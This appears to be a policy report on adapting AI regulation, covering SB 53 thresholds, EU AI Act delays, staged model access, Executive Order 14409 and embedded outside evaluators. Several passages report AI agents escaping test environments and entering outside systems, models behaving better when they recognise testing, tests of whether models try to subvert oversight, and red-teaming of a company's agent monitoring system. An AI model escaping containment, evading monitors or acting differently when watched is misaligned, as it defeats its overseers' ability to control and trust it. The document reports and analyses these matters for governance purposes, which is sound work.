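By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review the three definitions that together decide whom SB 53 covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass a bill to make them. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer directly. According to the committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators removed this power "to address opposition concerns", along with a requirement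 for independent audits. Two technology industry groups opposed the bill outright, three business associations opposed it unless amended, and Anthropic supported it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Who can change it | A state agency, with approval from a nine-member board | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature |
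| How often | Every year from 2027 | When necessary | Recommendations every year |
| What the agency cannot change | The $100 million cost floor | The focus on models | Anything |
| If nobody acts | The old threshold stays | The old threshold stays | The old threshold stays |

SB 53's review has useful criteria. The California Department of Technology must consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, how simple the test would be, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The department invited comments until 1 June 2026 and said it would publish them with the commenters' names, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. If it recommends a lower threshold and the legislature ignores it, the public will at least be able to see the recommendation.

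The threshold will probably need revisiting soon. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that algorithms often become twice as efficient every 16 months, so an unchanged threshold will miss new models as powerful as those it covers today. At that rate, in four years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth as many. The problem may also spread beyond California. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and a change to California's definition would not automatically alter theirs.

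### When change means delay

Legislators can also use flexibility to postpone a rule, as the EU did with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Duties for many high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and education, were due to apply on 2 August. But the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities to enforce the rules.

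In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Once the Commission confirmed that this support was ready, companies would have had six or twelve months to comply, depending on the type of system. This was in effect an if-then rule. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* reports that Parliament's committees rejected it by 101 votes to 9 because it left the date too uncertain. The final law set fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

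The Commission had proposed the same two dates as backstops, after which the duties would have applied even if the standards were unfinished. Its trigger could therefore only have made the duties apply earlier. Legislators chose fixed dates for certainty, but this meant accepting the longest delay possible under the Commission's proposal.

The trigger could also have let companies influence when their duties began, because they send many of the engineers on standards committees and could have affected how soon the standards were ready. A backstop limits this problem by preventing indefinite delay. Earlier backstops would have made the trigger more useful.

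The delay had practical reasons behind it as well as industry pressure. A company that has to comply without standards may spend heavily on the wrong measures, and a regulator without staff cannot check those measures. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that industry had been calling for a delay and that lawmakers "have heard that call". The amendment also made the law stricter in places by adding two bans, including one on AI "nudification" apps. It left the duties for general-purpose models in force, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

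The Omnibus was not planned adaptation as McCray and colleagues define it. Legislators reopened the law because its supporting institutions were late, and the legislators had little new evidence about how much harm high-risk systems cause. The Omnibus does show how fast a legislature can move under pressure, since the EU took it from proposal to law in eight months and finished six days before the deadline.

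### How often to review a rule

Eight months is quick for legislation but slow for AI. If an ability doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it has grown by a factor of

*G* = 2^(*m*/*d*)

The gap between METR's two estimates of the doubling time, 3.6 months and 196 days (about 6.4 months), matters little if rules are reviewed quarterly but a great deal if they are reviewed every three years.

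| Time since the evidence | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 36 months | 1,000-fold | 48-fold |

Rules lag behind the evidence because of both the time between reviews and the time it takes to turn findings into a rule. Suppose an agency gathers evidence every six months and needs another six to write a new rule. Just before each update takes effect, the rule in force is based on evidence that is 12 months old, and the ability may have grown tenfold. Reviewing every three months would cut this to nine months and less than sixfold growth. Keeping the six-month reviews but making decisions in three months would achieve the same result with half as many reviews. An agency may therefore gain more from faster procedures than from more frequent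 reviews.

SB 53's definitions are slow to update. The Department of Technology stopped taking comments in June 2026, and if the legislature changes the definitions in 2027, the new law will normally take effect in January 2028. Over those 19 months, an ability that doubles every 3.6 months on METR's measure would grow almost 40-fold. But the definitions are based on computing power. If algorithms become twice as efficient every 16 months, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a little more than half over the same period. A yearly review looks much more reasonable on that measure, because the right interval depends on how fast the quantity used in the rule changes, which may be much slower than the headline trend.

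A rule could also tie its reviews to the measurements, for example by requiring one whenever the best time horizon had quadrupled or a year had passed, whichever came first. At the current pace, reviews would come about every seven months, and less often if progress slowed. The regulator would need a measure that still worked on the strongest models, which METR has found increasingly hard to provide.

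Risk does not rise in proportion to a measure such as time horizon. Suppose that a cyberattack would take a skilled person 40 hours, and that a model's chance of completing it follows the curve METR fits to its tests, with the steepness *b* set at 1. The chance is about 1% for a model with a horizon of 24 minutes, 9% at 4 hours, 50% at 40 hours, 91% at 400 hours and 99% at 4,000 hours. Each step is a tenfold increase in horizon, but the middle two raise the chance by 41 percentage points each, and the first and last by only 8 each. A regulator who knew this would watch most closely as horizons approached the length of the dangerous task.

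Even a model that could complete the attack might cause no harm. Its developer may restrict who can use it, and defenders with the same model may fix the weakness first. Some dangerous projects also need laboratory equipment or materials that software cannot supply. The growth figures show how quickly evidence goes out of date, but not how strict the updated rule should be.

### Uncertainty, lobbying and delegated power

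Companies have good reason to dislike rules that keep changing. Training a frontier model takes months and a great deal of money, and a developer needs to know at the start which duties will apply at the end. McCray and colleagues speculate that firms prefer a poorly designed rule to one that might change and upset their plans. A legislature can reduce this uncertainty by publishing the criteria for changes and applying a new threshold only to models whose training starts after a notice period. However, a dangerous model already in training would then be exempt from the new duties. Applying those duties to any model that fails a safety test would reduce this risk but bring back some of the uncertainty.

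Fixed rules do not guarantee certainty either. European companies had two years' notice that the high-risk duties would apply on 2 August 2026, but those that prepared on time learned in the last week before that date that the duties had been postponed. A predictable procedure for changing a rule may serve companies better than a fixed date that politicians can move.

Every review is also an opportunity to lobby. Large companies can send lawyers and engineers each time, while a charity with a small staff may manage it only once. McCray and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups may oppose regular reviews for this reason, and Reuel and Undheim list regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator, among the dangers of adaptive governance. The separation of roles found in all five US programmes partly addresses this problem. If an independent body publishes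 its assessment of the evidence first, officials who then favour a company have to explain why they disagree with it. Keeping the existing rule in force when nobody acts also helps, because a company that wants a weaker rule then gains nothing by stalling, although a company that wants to block a stricter rule still benefits from delay.

Lobbyists also influence how legislators first write a law, so avoiding reviews would not keep them out. SB 53 lost the Attorney General's power to update its definitions before it passed. A company that wins a concession in a fixed law may keep it for decades, whereas a later review gives its opponents another chance to remove it.

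The objection to delegated power concerns democracy as well as efficiency, because voters cannot remove agency staff who write a bad definition as they can legislators. Winter and Bullock accept that unsupervised agency control over such important questions can raise constitutional problems in the United States. They would limit what the agency may decide and keep it answerable to Congress and the White House. US courts may be more receptive to an explicit grant of power than to an agency's creative reading of an old law. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes but recognised that Congress can expressly give an agency the authority to define a term.

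A narrow grant of authority might let an agency raise or lower a computing threshold by up to a factor of three each year, after publishing its evidence and reasons. The legislature would keep control of the duties and penalties. If algorithms become twice as efficient every 16 months, the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 1.7 a year, so the agency could keep pace. A surprise as large as DeepSeek's V3 would exceed the yearly limit. To cover that model, the agency would have had to lower a threshold of 10^26 operations by a factor of about 34, which would have taken four annual changes or a new law.

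## Staged access to new models

Agencies may take a year or more to change a threshold, but a developer can limit who uses a new model as soon as its training ends. Staged access means opening a model to successively larger groups, with a decision before each expansion. Starting with a small group limits the harm if something is wrong, and the developer can fix the problem or stop before more people use the model.

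Some practices look like staged access but lack one of its parts. If a company lets favoured customers try a model two weeks before launch, but nothing they report could change the launch date, it is running a marketing preview. If it sells a model only to hospitals and never intends to sell it to anyone else, it is restricting the model by type of user, and access never expands to other users. If it withholds a finished model for a month, it delays the release without learning anything from the delay.

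Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns by AI companies were a good first step, but that the companies needed to use the extra time for serious preventive controls. He also wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of ad hoc decisions.

### The stages

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can learn | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
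|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | How the model behaves in long, demanding work | Yes |
| Outside testers | A few specialist organisations | Whether the model has dangerous abilities or weak safeguards | Yes |
| Government | Security and testing agencies | Risks that take classified knowledge to assess | Yes |
| Trusted partners | Chosen companies and public bodies | How the model works in real systems | Yes |
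| The public | Anyone with an account | Rare faults, unexpected uses and determined misuse | Yes, but customers lose a service |
| Released weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | What people do once they can remove the safeguards | No |

Few models go through every stage, and the order varies. While a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June 2026. The last step, releasing the weights, is different in kind because nobody can recall weights that people have already copied. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. A developer therefore needs more evidence before it releases weights, even to a small group, than before it opens a service to the public.

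The early stages are often very short. miclchen used Claude to collect the published figures for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and checked some of them by hand. METR received OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, apparently the longest documented period for a recent model. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most systemic risks. Developers often don't disclose how long testers had, so these cases may not be typical. If a stage ends before the testers can reach a conclusion, the developer has little to base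 its next decision on.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI made staged access well known in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with universities that studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

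OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing progressively larger versions of the model. Anyone could download each version, so the company could not have reversed any release. In August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full model, two researchers from Brown University published their own replication of it, and withholding the original after that protected very little.

In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and let people use the model through an online service, at first only from a waiting list. It dropped the list in November 2021. Providing access through a service is closer to how developers stage access today, because the company can watch how people use the model and cut off anyone who abuses it. In August 2022, about seven months before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it.

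Solakuti, a news site, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to vetted organisations under a cybersecurity initiative called Project Glasswing, because the model was skilled at finding weaknesses in software. While OpenAI had been guessing in 2019 about how people might misuse GPT-2, Anthropic could point to thousands of real flaws that Mythos had already found. Attackers could have used any of these flaws to break into computers until someone fixed it.

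Access widened in June. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 together with Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model for general use that limited what users could do with it. Anthropic believed the safeguards it had built made this restricted version safe enough, but it had not concluded that Mythos itself was safe for everyone.

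### One model, two groups of users

Anthropic kept this arrangement for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes.

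Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes how access to the model depends on the request. Software checks each query, and if it flags one, a less capable model usually answers instead. Flagged cybersecurity queries go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Claude Opus 5. By default, Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

The safeguards make little difference to most users. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The safeguards hinder people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as a biology student who asks about viruses and gets a weaker answer. Anthropic had to revise the biology safeguards on Fable 5 because they flagged too many harmless questions.

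This arrangement restricts access to the most dangerous abilities by type of user, and Anthropic has announced no later stage at which everyone gets Mythos. But access has widened in other ways, from a few vetted organisations in April to a public version in June, and Anthropic has recently expanded the verification programmes. The most accurate description is staged access to the model, combined with a lasting restriction on some of its uses.

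The split also changes what testers need to check. They already know that the model is dangerous in some hands, so much depends on whether the software catches harmful queries and the programmes admit the right people. A user who found a reliable way past Fable's safeguards would have much of what Mythos offers, and a weakness of this kind led to the export order in June. Theft would be worse, because both versions share one set of weights and anyone who stole them could probably run the model with no safeguards.

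### Executive Order 14409

The US government gave itself a place in the sequence on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a process, in consultation with other officials. For a developer that takes part, the process would work like this:

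1. Agencies maintain a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and set a threshold on it.
2. The developer asks the government whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that crosses the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other trusted partners.
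5. The developer and the government together choose the partners that will have early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves the developer is voluntary. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits what agencies can do under the order, but a later clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

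The order widens access step by step, but staged access also requires a way to stop the next stage, and the order gives government testers none. If they discovered on the 29th day that a model could shut down a power grid, the developer would still decide whether to proceed. It would probably listen to the testers, and might fear what other agencies would do if it didn't.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part. Even the full 30 days contains only 20 to 22 working days, which barely meets the minimum the EU's Code describes as appropriate. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not be designated unless it was also good at hacking.

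Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold. But outsiders then cannot check whether the threshold is sensible, and developers may not know what it is. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists other weaknesses. Coverage would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or the reviews were too short to reveal the risks. The order provides no new money. It would also gather sensitive details about models and software flaws in federal systems, which could make those systems a target.

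Before the order, the National Institute of Standards and Technology already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their public release, though the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results. The order mainly added a formal designation and a government role in choosing partners.

### Waiting before internal use

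All these arrangements concern who outside the company can use a model. But a model that stays inside the company can still cause harm, as the escapes from test environments showed, and can help build a more capable successor before anyone outside has examined it.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, which *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) puts at perhaps 60 to 90 days.

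Anthropic had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had paused general release of new frontier models until its software for catching misuse improved, and limited internal use of one model until it had done more testing.

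These measures fit the definition of staged access to different degrees. The pause on releases and the limit on one model's internal use fit well because something has to improve before more people get access. The 14-day wait adds a stage inside the company, but as announced it ends on a fixed date, whatever the tests find. Under Amodei's proposed legislation, an agency could extend the wait substantially, so moving to the next stage would depend on the agency's decision. The training delay does not restrict access, since the model does not exist yet, but Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the delay if progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory by January.

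In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how much time these steps would gain. In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. Amodei expects the continuing research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the six weeks.

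The waits would have more effect if developers applied them to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate how much they would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

| Wait before each new model can help with research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
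|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each generation of models. It is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from one forecasting model, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

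Critics wanted much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might take AI to a critical level. The waits for those six generations would total 84 days. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown, but considers the waiting period worth practising. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

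The value of these steps depends on what people do with the time as well as on the number of days of delay. One hundred people working for six weeks do about 12 years of one person's work. If they fixed a weakness that would have let a thief copy the model, the delay would have been worthwhile even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only two days. But Anthropic could have reassigned those people without delaying anything, so only the work they finish before training begins counts as a benefit of the delay.

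### How many sessions it takes to find a fault

A simple calculation shows how much a small preview can miss. Suppose that a model has a fault that appears once in 100,000 sessions on average, such as deleting a user's files without permission. If sessions are independent of one another, the chance that the fault appears at least once in *n* sessions is

*P* = 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*

| Sessions | Chance that the fault appears at least once |
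|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.9% |

If 40 partners each ran 25 sessions a day, they would complete 10,000 sessions in ten days and would probably not see a fault that occurs about once in 100,000 sessions. They would need 300 days to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If the public then ran 10 million sessions a day, the fault would appear about 100 times on the first day.

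A preview without problems can still miss rare faults. As a rule of thumb, after *n* sessions without a particular fault, a developer can be 95% confident only that it occurs in less than 3/*n* of sessions, or about 1 in 3,300 if *n* is 10,000. If the public then ran 10 million sessions a day, a fault just below that rate would appear about 3,000 times a day.

Somebody also has to notice the fault. If users recognised and reported only one case in five, the chance of learning about it in 300,000 sessions would fall from 95% to 45%. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 without knowing that an early version had entered outside systems during a test.

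A developer can improve its chances by deliberately looking for faults. If testers wrote prompts that made the fault 100 times as likely, 3,000 sessions would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing it. A few skilled testers can therefore be more useful than thousands of ordinary users, but only for faults they have thought of.

Another method is to open the model to a random 1% of the public first. At 100,000 sessions a day, three days would give a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and it would appear about three times on average. If everyone had access, it would appear about 300 times in those three days. A random sample also includes teenagers, people in distress and people who write in less common languages, whom a preview for security companies would not reach.

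Releasing a model to a random sample of users reveals accidents better than it reveals misuse. Only one user in a million may want to attack a hospital, and a random 1% of the public probably won't include that person. If it does, the developer may not find out until the attack happens. For such dangers, a developer learns more from expert testers who try to break the safeguards, and vetted partners are safer first users than a random sample of the public.

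### Whether defenders use the head start

Previews for trusted partners also give defenders time to repair their own systems before attackers get the same tool, whether or not anyone finds faults in the model. Executive Order 14409 relies on this idea, and so did the first release of Mythos.

The head start helps only if someone finds a flaw, confirms that it is real, writes a patch and gets people to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but the later steps still depend partly on software maintainers, some of them volunteers. Suppose partners find 1,000 flaws on the first day of a 30-day preview, and maintainers can fix 20 a day. On the day of release, 400 flaws would remain. If only half of the affected organisations had installed the patches for the other 600, the preview would have removed 30% of the original exposure.

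The order addresses this problem by setting up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm what they find and decide which patches to distribute first. Without it, ten partners might each report the same flaw to one overworked maintainer.

A developer could also begin the next stage once enough repairs are done, rather than on a set date, for example when organisations have fixed 90% of the most serious flaws. But slow organisations could then delay the release for everyone, and the developer cannot wait indefinitely, because competitors will catch up. Ordinary models can also catch up with restricted ones. On the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench, Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. The restricted Mythos 5.1 had scored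 61.7%. Holding back one model therefore provides a head start only until a similarly capable model is released, unless developers put safeguards on that one too.

### Who is left out

Vetting favours organisations that are already well defended. A large bank has security engineers who can fill in an application, test a new model and act on the results. A small hospital may run the same vulnerable software with only one technician, who also has other IT duties.

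Executive Order 14409 directs agencies to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear how the government would pay for the expanded services. Access alone would also do little for a rural hospital's technician, who needs patches that install automatically or an outside company to do the work.

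Organisations in other countries have even less claim on an American preview, although many run the same software. They benefit when partners find flaws in widely used programs and the makers send the patches to everyone, but not when a partner uses the model to repair software that only it uses. A preview that gave priority to shared software, such as operating systems and the open-source components inside thousands of products, would protect far more people than just its partners.

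## Which organisations do the work, and who checks them

Every stage of a release needs somebody to test the model and somebody to decide whether the results are good enough to continue. Five kinds of organisation do this work for frontier AI, and their strengths are very different.

| | Access to information | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complete | Deepest on their own models | Hours | None | Can stop their own releases |
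| Government testing institutes | Whatever companies agree to provide | High | Days to weeks | From companies, but not from ministers | Advice only |
| A regulator (the EU AI Office) | A legal right to documents and models | Growing, with outside help | Months | From companies; part of the European Commission | Can fine companies and restrict models |
| A security agency (the NSA) | Secret intelligence, plus models from developers that take part | High on cyberattacks | Up to 30 days for each model | From companies, but it has its own uses for software flaws | Can designate a model but not block it |
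| Independent evaluators | Set by agreement with each company | High, but few people | Weeks to months | Depends on their funding and terms | Publicity |

### Developers as their own judges

A developer sees every test result and can cancel a release the same day, but it also chooses what to tell outsiders. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to twofold.

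They found out because METR had read the private version and could publish its view. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had said that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR thought the survey's sample and questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk. Neither review gave METR any power over what Anthropic did next.

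### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department, test frontier models for their governments. Companies give them access voluntarily, and may show more to a tester that cannot fine them. But a company in a hurry can offer very little time. The British institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6.

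An institute that is independent of AI companies can still depend on the government. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the US administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. CAISI could still advise officials, but outsiders could no longer compare its findings with a company's claims.

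Cooperation between governments depends on politics too. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. But in September 2026 the US government reportedly asked to test new models before Britain's institute does.

The order of testing matters because time before a release is short. Suppose a developer allows 20 working days and each institute needs 15. Both can finish if they test at the same time, but if the British institute has to wait for the American one, it gets only five days. The United States might have good reasons to go first, since the leading Western developers are American and its testers might find something they would not want to share even with an ally. But a second assessment is most useful when the second institute has enough time to do it. The institutes could test at the same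 time and leave only the classified questions to the Americans. Britain has little leverage to insist on this while its access depends on the goodwill of American companies.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the legal powers that the testing institutes lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can:

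1. demand documents and information from a developer;
2. evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk;
3. require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
4. fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

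A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.2 billion, whereas New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. The power to evaluate also makes the regulator less dependent on what companies choose to reveal.

The office first sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the agents that had escaped from test environments. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

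Both companies may have a defence. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover the escapes. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape from a simulation fits that definition poorly, even though an agent that breaks into another company's systems is acting in the real world.

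The exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market, so the Commission's position is stronger for models already on sale at the time and weaker for cases such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which entered outside systems in January, weeks before the model's release. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have promised to manage risks over a model's whole life, including its development, but a voluntary promise cannot extend the Act's scope. If the lawyers are right, the EU would need to amend the law to cover some of the most dangerous tests.

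### Why evaluators want to work inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to see a model only when it was nearly finished, and often could not talk about what they found. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a confidentiality agreement and did not regard it as an audit. Nobody formally expected the work to affect the companies' decisions about release.

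Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. An evaluator inside the company can examine training records and everyday use as well as test results.

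Direct access has already helped outsiders find flaws in AI companies' safeguards. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March and more at OpenAI in October.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same at his company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do.

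A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations' terms differ. Apollo Research published its terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), as did Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
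|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people; Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | A team approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Similar access to the company's risk assessment teams | Four agreed questions about whether models try to subvert oversight | Selected alignment tests and a handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
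| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within preset categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Timing | METR published its first assessment under the arrangement a week after the work ended | OpenAI can ask for a delay | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for a delay |
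| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; OpenAI must confirm claims based on staff conversations unless Apollo can establish them independently | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale agrees, and told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for such work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

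Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it does not meet Altman's promise. This judgement is fair. METR's terms at OpenAI are looser than some of the others, since it can set its own priorities within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. But METR's first assessment there covers only that run.

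The rule about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction, because outsiders have no other way to learn about these models. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see them, but the public will not. The rule on staff conversations is easier to defend, since a casual remark may be wrong. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a claim, which makes it harder for the company to suppress one unnoticed.

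### What METR's access produced

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic shows how much such assessments depend on redaction, even with generous access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

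Readers have to take much of this on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. METR published a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is far better than redacting without saying so, but other experts still cannot check the reasoning.

Redaction is especially harmful while the science is young. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. An auditor checks a claim against an agreed standard, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. They need to see one another's evidence to develop one. Anthropic's concern about helping its competitors is also serious, but the company decides for itself which details would help them. A neutral person, such as a retired judge or a government scientist, could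 read the full text and settle disputed redactions without publishing any secrets.

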